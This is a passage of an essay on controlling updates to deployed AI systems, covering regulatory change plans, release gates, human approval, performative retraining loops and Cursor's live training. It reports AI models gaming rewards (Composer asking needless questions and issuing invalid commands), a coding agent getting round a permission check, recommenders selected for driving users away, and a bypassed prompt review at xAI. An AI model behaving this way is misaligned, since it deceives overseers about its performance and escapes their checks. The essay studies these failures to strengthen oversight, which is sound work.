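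*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of records up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025, so use is growing. The reviewers scored the public documents against the FDA's guidance on a scale from 0 to 8, and the average was 5. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the device's own summary did not match, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand.

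Dabek and colleagues regard the low uptake as a possible missed opportunity and conclude that manufacturers face barriers nobody has yet identified. One may be the time it takes to write a plan, which lawyers quoted in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025) warned companies not to underestimate. Some companies may also not want to retrain often. Counting plans cannot show how often manufacturers use them or whether patients do better after the updates. The gaps in the public summaries are more troubling, because outsiders cannot judge a procedure without seeing its triggers and monitoring.

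### The European Union's rule on planned changes

The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system. This is a documented check against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that this is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

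Suppose a company documents that it will retrain its credit-scoring system every quarter on new repayment data, and that error rates for each group of applicants will stay within stated limits. Retraining that follows this plan needs no new assessment. Using the system to screen job applicants would change its purpose, so it would need one. An unplanned switch to a new data source would need one only if it affected compliance, which the company would have to check.

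*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan has to be, and treats the FDA's guidance as the most developed model available. This vagueness matters more in Europe than it would in the United States, because the FDA reads a plan before authorising it and can authorise the device without the plan if problems remain. Under the AI Act, providers of many stand-alone systems carry out the assessment themselves, so the company that writes the plan may also decide whether it is specific enough.

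Nobody has to comply with these rules yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to systems built into regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies.

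### US guidance for banks

American bank supervisors have also revised their guidance on models. SR 26-2, issued on 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7, but Akhtyamov reports that it does not cover generative or agentic AI. A bank can therefore use the guidance to plan updates to a conventional credit model, but it has no equivalent guidance on approving changes to language-model agents that screen clients, even though it remains responsible for the results. Akhtyamov's proposal to change only the harness is partly meant to fill this gap.

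### How much a plan should permit

One worry about authorising changes in advance is that a company could write a plan broad enough to permit almost anything. "Retraining to improve performance" might describe a small adjustment or a completely different model. Supporters can reply that the FDA insists on specific, testable changes within the intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise emphasises that an authorised plan does not give general permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

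The Fibresolve case suggests that this reply is only partly right. IMVARIA specified its change beforehand and followed the protocol, yet the change included a new kind of network and three new inputs, so a specific plan can still allow large changes. The acceptance test is then the main protection for patients, and a reviewer should probably spend more time on the margin and the test data than on the list of changes.

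A narrow plan has the opposite problem, because its writers have to foresee what the service will need. For example, a plan for the scam filter might let the platform retrain it every month on newly labelled posts with the same objective. The platform may release a candidate if it misses no more scams than the first approved version and holds back at most 0.2 percentage points more of the harmless posts than that version did.

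If scammers invent a new story about unpaid parcel fees, the plan covers the response because the posts still consist of text and images. The plan fixes how the filter learns but not which scams it learns about, which is the best answer to the objection that the plan is too narrow. If the scammers put their message in an audio clip, however, the filter needs a new input and the platform needs a new authorisation, as the skin-lesion software did for the heat-sensing camera. Scammers who noticed the delay in authorisation would have good reason to use more audio.

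The platform could prepare for this by including emergency measures in the plan, such as sending all posts with audio to human reviewers for a limited time. It could also ask for a quicker way to amend the plan. The FDA accepts a simpler application for some amendments when well-established methods exist for evaluating the change. Neither step would make it faster to find labelled examples of a new scam, because a plan removes only the final wait for the authority's approval.

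Medicine offers little evidence on how well plans cope with opponents, because none of the FDA's six example devices faces one. Patients and scanners vary, but a lung disease does not change in response to the software that detects it.

### When a permitted update confuses its users

An update can fully follow the plan and still leave users unable to understand the system they rely on. Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem update opacity. It occurs when an expert user cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

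The Fibresolve results include cases of this kind. The two versions agreed on 96.7 per cent of the 300 patients, so they disagreed on 10. Given the totals for each version, the second must have been correct for 8 of these patients and the first for the other 2. This is an improvement overall, but a doctor who sees that a patient's answer has changed cannot tell from the totals whether the new answer is correct.

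Users also learn how a particular version behaves. A nurse may learn that the alarm on a patient monitor is usually false when a patient has just been moved. After the device is retrained, that may no longer be true, and the nurse's habit of discounting the alarm becomes dangerous even though the device has improved. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that the information a user needs may not exist, may be in technical documents that nobody on the ward can open in time, or may be too technical to use. Telling users about every change would not help, because they would soon stop reading the notices.

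They propose deciding in advance which changes to disclose. The provider chooses n measurable qualities, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight, and measures them over time. If m(t) is the list of results at time t, a function L sorts it into one of K levels:

T(t) = L(m(t)).

In the simplest example, accuracy is the only quality, and the levels change at 0.68 and 0.9. If accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.91, the system remains at the highest level and stays in service without reassessment. If it falls to 0.89, the system moves down a level, which is a reason to escalate. Within each level, a second set of thresholds determines when the provider informs the users whose work a change affects, even though the system is still permitted to operate. Users might well hear about the fall from 0.97 to 0.91.

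Ferrario and Hatherley prefer distinct levels to a continuous scale so that small fluctuations don't lead to repeated reassessments. However, a system whose accuracy hovers around a boundary of 0.9 would still cross it repeatedly. They also let each provider choose the measures and thresholds and justify them case by case. A provider could therefore set the disclosure thresholds so high that users were rarely told anything.

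A larger difficulty is that the scheme reports changes in overall measures, while update opacity concerns particular outputs. The FDA raises a more direct remedy in its list of questions for manufacturers. It asks whether they will run earlier patients' data, where available, through the updated model, and whether they plan to tell anyone about clinically meaningful differences. For Fibresolve, rerunning the data would identify the 10 patients whose results had changed, and their doctors could review those scans.

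## The case for automatic release gates, and what human sign-off adds

Under a change plan, a company's own staff may still approve each version. Many engineers would drop that step for ordinary updates. They practise continuous delivery, which means keeping software ready for release at all times and releasing it in small pieces. They think small, frequent changes that pass automatic tests are safer than a large change that waits for a committee's approval.

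Suppose each change to a program has a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. If a team releases 20 changes one at a time and one goes wrong, it knows at once which change to undo. If it saves the 20 changes for a monthly meeting, the combined release has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one serious fault, and engineers have to search all 20 changes to find any fault. The expected number of faults is the same either way, but small releases make each fault easier to find and undo.

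The argument applies less well to models. A small code change affects a few lines, but retraining the scam filter on one week of posts can change every weight. A weekly version will usually be closer to the one before it than a monthly version, and engineers looking for the cause of a fault have only a week of new labels to search. But they cannot tell from the size of the update which posts the new version will treat differently.

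### What DORA found about outside approval

Supporters most often cite evidence from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud. The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. However, its measures of approval were new that year, so its finding on approval rests on the roughly 1,000 people who answered in 2019.

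DORA (2019) rated teams on how often they release, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of their releases need immediate repair (the change fail rate). It then sorted respondents into four groups. According to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, by the software engineer Martin Fowler, the best teams released many times a day with a fail rate below 15 per cent, while the lowest group took months to release a change and had a fail rate of 46 to 60 per cent.

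Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if their organisation required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Its data did support an indirect link, in which extra approvals slow the process down, teams release larger batches less often, and the larger batches fail more. One sentence in the report describes heavy approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures. This is probably an error, since the next paragraph contradicts it and the team's 2018 book, *Accelerate*, reported no correlation.

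A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the approvals or the poor performance came first. DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. A company that did this would appear in the data as slow and heavily controlled even if the approvals had helped. The researchers controlled for industry and company size, but not for how old or complex a company's systems are. They recruited through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on, so the sample leans towards people who already know continuous delivery and may dislike approval boards. The link between approvals and performance was statistically weaker than most others in the model (p < 0.05, where most had p < 0.001).

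The definition of failure is a bigger problem for AI services, because the change fail rate counts only releases with faults that somebody noticed and had to repair immediately. A scam filter that gradually holds back more harmless posts in one language would count as a successful release.

Other industry surveys agree in part. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management correlates strongly with better availability, but that sending every change to a board does not correlate with better availability or fewer failures. In Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, the firms with the most effective change management had more automated testing and less manual approval.

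None of this is evidence against human review itself, and removing people from the decision altogether would need further evidence to justify it. DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review every change, with automatic tests in support. It objects to approval by people so far from the work that they may not understand what a change will do.

### More changes reach the same gate

AI has increased the number of changes that need checking. In 2024, DORA estimated that every 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 per cent less throughput (the volume and speed of changes) and 7.2 per cent more instability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025, found that greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. DORA now measures instability by the change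 fail rate and the share of releases that are unplanned repairs. Effect sizes are hard to compare between the two years because, as DORA's lead Nathen Harvey told TechTarget, the 2025 analysis uses standard deviations.

Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, attribute the instability to volume, since more changes without strong automated testing lead to more failures. That fits the case for gates, though the survey is already dated in one respect, because in mid-2025 61 per cent of respondents had never let an AI agent work in the background without direct oversight.

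DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) builds on the same research. It warns of a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code, and advises companies to expand testing and change approval as the volume of code grows. According to InfoQ (2026), DORA sees this as a reason to invest in automated testing and small batches rather than to delay using AI.

Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives much larger figures for 2026, associating AI with a 441 per cent rise in the median time a proposed change spends in review and a 242.7 per cent rise in incidents per change. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering teams, so the direction of these figures is more reliable than their size.

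### Whether approvers catch what tests miss

Supporters of human approval reply that a test checks only what somebody thought to measure. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, note that a program can pass its tests without being secure or well written. The scam filter's tests might contain no appeals for disaster relief because there had been no disaster when the team wrote them. A candidate that held back every such appeal would pass. An approver who had just read about an earthquake might test the candidate on a few appeals and reject it. She might also reject a good candidate because an election was two days away and a mistake would be unusually harmful.

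Human sign-off helps only if a reviewer's objection can affect the release. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 even though some testers felt the model was slightly off. The reviewer also has to notice that something is wrong, which experiments suggest is harder than it sounds.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation, or on its silence, instead of checking for oneself. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid.

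Experience only partly protects people from automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms next to a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. An approver who opens a report showing that a candidate update has passed every test is in a similar position.

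A good automatic gate makes human review harder, because it removes most bad candidates before a person sees them, and people are poor at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

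Reviewers also become less attentive during long reviews, at least to some faults. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) gave 106 participants a code change with two planted defects in different files. The odds of finding one defect were 64 per cent lower when its file came last instead of first, but the order made no difference for the other.

None of these experiments involved approving a model update, and an approver with half a day for the review may do better than a student watching gauges. Operators could test this by occasionally slipping a candidate with a known fault into the queue and counting how often approvers reject it. They could also withhold the test results until approvers have seen the posts on which the candidate and the current model disagree, so that approvers form their own view first.

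### When approval becomes a formality

Even a perfectly attentive approver is limited by the time available for each review. Suppose a careful review of the scam filter takes six hours, with one hour for the test report and five for reading 200 posts on which the candidate and the incumbent disagree, at a minute and a half each. If the platform has three approvers who can each spare ten hours a week, together they can complete five careful reviews a week.

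If the platform makes U updates a week, each update gets 30/U hours. After the hour for the report, the approver has time to read

n = 40 × (30/U − 1)

posts. Now suppose that the candidate wrongly holds back disaster appeals, and that these make up 2 per cent of the disagreements. If the approver reads a random selection, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Updates per week | Hours per update | Posts read | Chance of seeing the fault |
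|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 200 | 98% |
| 10 | 3 | 80 | 80% |
| 15 | 2 | 40 | 55% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 20 | 33% |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

At 30 updates a week, the approver reads only the report on tests the gate has already applied, so approval is a formality. Approval loses much of its value long before that point. At 15 updates a week, the approver is only slightly more likely than not to come across the fault, and may still fail to recognise it. Cursor's fastest pace, a version every five hours, would mean about 34 versions a week. Reviewing them all carefully would take about 20 approvers, and each six-hour review would last longer than the gap between versions.

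Even at the slow pace of five updates a week, careful review takes 1,560 hours a year for 260 updates. If 2 per cent of the candidates that pass the gate are harmful, approvers will see about five harmful ones a year. If they catch half of them, each harmful release they prevent takes 600 hours of review. That may be justified for a filter that could block appeals after an earthquake, but hardly for one that sorts holiday photos.

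Practice at the leading companies is somewhere in between. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, according to Decrypt, that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People therefore remain heavily involved even at a company with strong reasons to automate. But steering and contributing are part of making a change, so the figure does not show how many finished changes a person examined before release, or how often that person rejected one. Someone who has guided an AI agent through a change may understand the result well, but may also be reluctant to reject it. A more useful figure would be the share of changes that passed every test but that a person then rejected for a reason that proved correct.

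### How a change to Grok avoided review

Approval can also fail because someone bypasses it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes.

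xAI gave its explanation in a statement quoted by VentureBeat. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a code review process that covered prompt changes, and the person had circumvented it. The company did not explain how. Engadget adds that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved either. Whatever xAI's rules required, its live service accepted a prompt that nobody had properly approved.

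xAI reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, and promised further checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and announced a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Anyone can now read and criticise the published prompts, but readers have to trust that the bot is running the same text. There was also reason to doubt promises alone, because xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an earlier incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

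An automatic gate would not have helped if the same person could have bypassed it too. A stronger control is to make the servers reject any version that lacks a valid approval. For the scam filter, the release system could compute a fingerprint of the approved weights and harness and sign it with a secret key. The servers would check the signature before loading anything, so an engineer with access to the servers but not the key could no longer install a prompt on their own.

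Staff will still want a way around the lock in an emergency, and a slower approval process gives them a stronger case for one. DORA therefore advises companies to make their regular process fast and reliable enough for emergency changes too.

### Approval according to risk

DORA's guidance also lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because it leaves reviewers too little attention for the changes that need it. It recommends flagging high-risk changes early for closer review. For the scam filter, a candidate retrained on the usual kind of data with the same objective could be released without human sign-off if it passed the automatic gate. One approver would examine a candidate trained on labels from a new source. Two people, at least one from outside the team, would have to approve any change to the objective, the permissions or the tests.

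Tiers reduce the number of updates that need careful review. If 26 of the 30 weekly updates are routine, careful review of the other four takes 24 hours. The approvers then have six hours left, enough to spot-check one routine update.

Sorting changes into tiers is the weak point, because engineers who want a quick release have a reason to call their change routine. A program should therefore assign the tier from a list of what the change modifies. The size of a change is a poor guide to its tier, since a single sentence in a prompt can alter thousands of answers. Small losses from routine changes add up, so the current version should also be compared occasionally with the first approved one.

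### Approving the tests instead of the versions

People could also approve the test criteria and let the gate apply them to each version. Alenezi gives this idea a precise form. A specification consists of a set of test cases D, a list of measures m₁, m₂ and so on, and a threshold τ for each measure. If B(c) is the behaviour of candidate c, the candidate is acceptable when

mⱼ(B(c), D) ≤ τⱼ for every j,

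with the inequality reversed for measures where higher is better. The specification is itself a file with a version number, so people can review a change to it in the same way as a change to code.

For the scam filter, the approver would read the test posts, the measures and the limits perhaps once a month. An important advantage is that if she notices the tests contain no disaster appeals and has some added, every later version is tested on them, whereas a refusal stops only one candidate. She can also do this without holding up a release. The arrangement resembles a change plan, except that the company can amend its criteria in a day and no outside authority checks them.

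That freedom is also a risk, because a team whose candidate narrowly misses a threshold can make it pass by moving the threshold. Changes to the tests therefore belong in the strictest tier. Zhou and colleagues add that if a team also builds its updates from cases related to the tests, adaptation to the tests can look like general progress, so some of the test posts should stay hidden from whoever trains the filter.

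Approving release criteria doesn't cover one-day reasons to hold back an update, such as the election. The platform would need a separate power to pause releases, which it could use quickly, without reviewing a candidate.

### Keeping the proposer away from the decision

Both arrangements assume that whoever proposes an update cannot also approve it. Rules for payment cards and US government systems often require someone other than the author to approve a change, which is called segregation of duties. DORA accepts a teammate's review for this purpose if the system records who approved what. A teammate usually understands the change far better than a distant board does, but may share the author's deadline.

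The separation becomes more important when an AI system proposes the updates. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divides each round of improvement into generating candidate changes, selecting one, and committing it to the system. The paper describes a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, stores the trick as a reusable skill and earns a high score for the finished task. If the evaluator rewards completed tasks without checking permissions, it will keep selecting such tricks, and models trained on the agent's work may inherit them. The paper calls for independent verification and authorisation of updates.

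Independence can mean two things here. The first is restricted access, meaning that the program that retrains the scam filter should not be able to edit the test posts, their labels or the thresholds, or to install its own candidate. This protects at least against the program itself causing what Gong and colleagues call evaluator drift, a change over time in the criteria for judging updates.

The second is independence of judgement, which restricted access does not provide. An evaluator can remain unchanged and still be biased, and it will then make the same mistake about every candidate. If one copy of a language model rewrites the filter's prompt and another copy grades the result, the second is likely to overlook the same faults as the first. Grading with a different model would help if the two models have different weaknesses, which the operators can check by testing both models on candidates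 with known faults.

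## The case that a fixed objective does not bound what the loop learns

A service's behaviour may change even if an independent evaluator applies the same tests to every version. Sceptics argue that the deployed version influences the data engineers use to train its successor, so the same objective can favour a different model each time. They add that retraining is a search for whatever scores well, and every round is another chance to find a way of doing so that nobody intended.

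Even if a person approves every version, what a system learns can change while its objective stays fixed. A platform's scam filter might aim to match reviewers' labels, and the platform could keep that objective for years. But the posts that reviewers label depend on which scams the last filter missed and which honest sellers left because it kept holding up their posts.

### Predictions that change the data

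A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and study what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on the resulting data. Fraud detection is one of their examples, because fraudsters adapt to the detector.

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that arises while that model is in service. Retraining then means choosing

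θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z drawn from D(θₜ).

The loss ℓ is the fixed objective, but the data change each round because they depend on the previous version of the model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the strength of the response, meaning that the data shift by at most ε units when the parameters move by one unit. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how sharply the loss must rise away from its lowest point. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if that ratio is below 1.

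Their proof includes a simple case that applies to the bank. Suppose the bank predicts the percentage it will lose on a class of loans and sets its interest rate accordingly. If it predicted no loss, it would lose 1 per cent, and each point of predicted loss adds ε points of actual loss through the higher rate. The first version predicts zero. Each retraining minimises the squared error by setting the prediction to the loss observed under the previous version. For squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is that ε is less than 1.

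| Version | Prediction, ε = 0.5 | Error after release | Prediction, ε = 1.5 | Error after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.13 | 4.75 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.06 | 8.13 | 5.06 |

With ε at 0.5, the predictions approach 2 per cent and the error halves with each update. With ε at 1.5, both the predictions and the errors keep growing. In this second case, a bank that never updated its model would do better, because its error would stay at 1 point. Yet every candidate would pass a release gate that compared it with the incumbent on the latest data, because the candidate fits those data perfectly and the incumbent does not.

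Operators can tell whether a loop is settling or diverging from its error after release, but not from a test on last month's data. They should record the error they expect from each version and compare it with the actual error. If the gap grows over several releases, they should stop retraining, even if each new candidate looks better than the current version.

Smaller updates sometimes help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes retraining with an added penalty that slows change and prevents large jumps between versions. An approval rule could do something similar by limiting how far a candidate may differ from the current model.

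Whether this works depends on the direction of the response. Suppose an app predicts the delay on a road, in minutes more or less than usual. The delay would be 1 minute if the app predicted none, but each minute of predicted delay diverts enough drivers to cut the actual delay by 1.5 minutes. Full retraining gives predictions of 0, 1, −0.5 and 1.75, with widening swings. If each update goes only halfway to the newly fitted value, the predictions are 0, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.406, and settle near 0.4. Half steps help the bank much less. With ε at 1.5, its error would still grow by 25 per cent per release instead of 50.

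If the response is abrupt, there may be no stable model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Scammers with two tricks could produce the same pattern by always using the one the current filter missed. The platform might then approve the same two filters in turn for years, unless it kept old scams in the training data.

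### How far the theory applies

The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Neural network losses generally do not curve this way as the weights change. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning method with sublinear regret converges to stability. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best single model chosen in hindsight, and it is sublinear if the average per round shrinks to zero. Retraining on only the newest data can fail to achieve sublinear regret, so people should review the choice of how much old data to keep.

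Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever someone deploys it. This assumption is harder to satisfy for a service with opponents. For example, scammers who have learned from earlier filters won't react to an old filter as they did the first time.

The amount of data required is also a problem. With finite samples, the condition tightens to ε < γ/(2β). The number of examples the proof requires per round grows roughly as (1/εδ)ᵐ, where δ is the desired precision and m is the number of dimensions in the data. With ten dimensions and εδ at 0.1, that is on the order of ten billion examples per round. Retraining may well settle with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

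Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with the records of 18,357 loan applicants. The simulated applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to seem less likely to default. Retraining settled within a few rounds if the features were hard to alter, and failed to settle if they were easy enough to alter. Because the applicants followed a formula, the simulation doesn't measure how strongly real people respond. Nobody knows ε, the strength of that response, for most services, and an approver can't learn it from the candidate model's test report alone.

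### Settling on a bad version

A loop that settles may still settle on a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is within 2Lε/γ of the best one, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data, so a weak response does little harm. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses a case with a stronger response, with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, in which methods that look for a stable model converge to the worst one possible, the model with the highest loss on the data it produces.

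For example, suppose a news site chooses how much space θ, from 0 to 1, to give to local news. The benefit is the readers' interest z multiplied by the space, minus a penalty of θ²/2. Interest depends on coverage, with z = 0.75θ. At full space, interest is 0.75 and the net benefit is 0.25. At that level of interest, cutting the space to 0.75 maximises the objective, and a test on current data predicts a benefit of 0.28. After the release, interest falls to 0.56 and the benefit to 0.14. The next update cuts the space again and also passes its test. The site ends up with no local news and no benefit, although every update did better in its test than the version it replaced.

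This example also shows a weakness in comparing each candidate with the first approved version. Once readers have lost interest, the first version would look wasteful in a test on current data. The site would have to put it back in service long enough for interest to recover to find out that it was better. The comparison therefore needs the first version's results from when it was in service, as well as its score on current data.

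### Selecting the versions that change their users

In these examples, the change in the data was a side effect of retraining. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a more troubling case, in which training favours models because they change the data.

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Suppose engineers judge a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions improve, or because its recommendations drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to drive readers away exists whenever doing so would raise the score. Ordinary training may not teach the recommender to act on this incentive, because each update is based only on the current prediction. Krueger and colleagues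 call such an incentive hidden, and they tested what might reveal it.

In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be zero in the next round. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes all of the other number's variance in the next.

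The other test is a repeated game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating takes away half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, so the researchers treat cooperation as a failure and a sign that training has started to favour giving up reward now to improve later conditions.

They then added an outer selection loop called population-based training. It trains several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the reward stayed the same. But a learner that happened to make the choice that lowered its immediate reward had easier conditions afterwards, so it scored higher at the next selection and the loop copied it. Ordinary learners almost never failed either test without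 the outer loop, but large populations often failed with it.

Some learners failed even when selection followed every step, so selection over a longer period is not the only cause. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so its score includes the benefit of the earlier move. Q-learning, a standard method, made the same error without an outer loop, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

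Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. The outer loop produced accurate recommenders sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster. The outer loop caused more of this shift than ordinary training only among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, and caused less below that level. A control that worked on a weak model might therefore fail on a better one.

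A company's release process can act as an outer loop in the same way. Suppose the platform runs different scam filters in ten regions, and each quarter it copies the one whose decisions reviewers overturn least often. One filter repeatedly delays posts by small traders who write in an unusual dialect, and many of them leave. The remaining posts in that region are easier to judge, so reviewers overturn fewer of this filter's decisions than any other's, and the platform installs it everywhere. Nothing in the objective refers to these traders, but the person who approves the filter for its low overturn rate has unknowingly selected one that scored well because it drove them away.

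Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that when one learner makes conditions easier, another gets the benefit. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, though learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time in some settings with small populations and frequent selection. It didn't work in the news simulation, so rotating filters among regions would be a weak safeguard on its own. The platform could instead score all ten filters on the same pool of posts from every region and report, alongside the error rates, how many users left each region.

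The researchers designed these small environments to make shift possible, so the results cannot show how common the problem is in commercial systems. But they show that people can change how a learner raises its score by changing how they select among learners, without changing how it is scored. Change control should therefore cover the selection procedure as well as the objective.

### Live retraining at Cursor

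Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a commercial example of a loop that trains on its own effects. In the cycle that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026, Cursor derives the rewards for each update from billions of tokens (small pieces of text) of users' interactions with the current version. It deploys the updated model if its test suites, including CursorBench, show no significant regressions.

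Cursor uses a five-hour cycle so that the training data come from the version it is updating, or nearly the same one. Older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor also ran A/B tests, in which different users got different versions. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are useful, but Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

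In the same loop, Composer also learned to issue invalid commands and ask needless clarifying questions, which let it avoid bad scores without doing better work. The questions were harder to fix because asking is often right when a request is unclear, so Cursor could not simply forbid it. But nothing in the reward eventually made further questions a bad choice, and without intervention the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

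Some release tests would have missed this fault or even scored it as an improvement. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests are easy and users keep 95 per cent of the model's edits, while the other 20 are risky and users keep half of the edits. Users then keep 86 of 100 edits. If the model instead answers every risky request with a question, it makes only 80 edits and users keep 76 of them, or 95 per cent. A test based on the share of edits that users keep would show a rise from 86 to 95 per cent, although the model was making fewer edits.

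Jackson and colleagues reply that models find it harder to get away with cheating in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so every attempt to cheat becomes in effect a bug report. Users do notice when a coding assistant keeps asking questions, and a simulation may not reproduce their irritation.

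However, the reply depends on whether the reward captures what users want. Jackson and colleagues argue that if it does, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Both faults arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Cursor discovered through monitoring that the model was asking too many questions, which suggests that users' reactions had not corrected the problem through the reward. Users can also react only to what they see, and they currently respond within about an hour. An edit that works but contains a security hole might cause no complaint for months. Scam victims are even less able to react, since they may never learn that a filter scored the post.

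Cursor stopped both faults by changing the reward, so keeping its objective strictly fixed would have left both loopholes open. But if engineers revise the objective whenever they dislike the resulting behaviour, the real limit on the loop is their judgement about which behaviours need correcting. I think this is the sceptics' best argument against relying on a fixed objective, because it comes from a working product and doesn't depend on a hostile user or a careless approver.

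Engineers should still be able to repair a reward quickly, but they should record the repair as a change to the objective, with its own approval and tests, because a repair can itself do damage, as a reward signal added to GPT-4o did. While they wait for approval, they can pause retraining and leave the last good version in service, so that further training does not reinforce the loophole. They also need measures that are not part of the reward. For Composer, the editing rate was one such measure. For the scam filter, it might be the share of honest posts held back in each language.

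### Narrow training with broad effects

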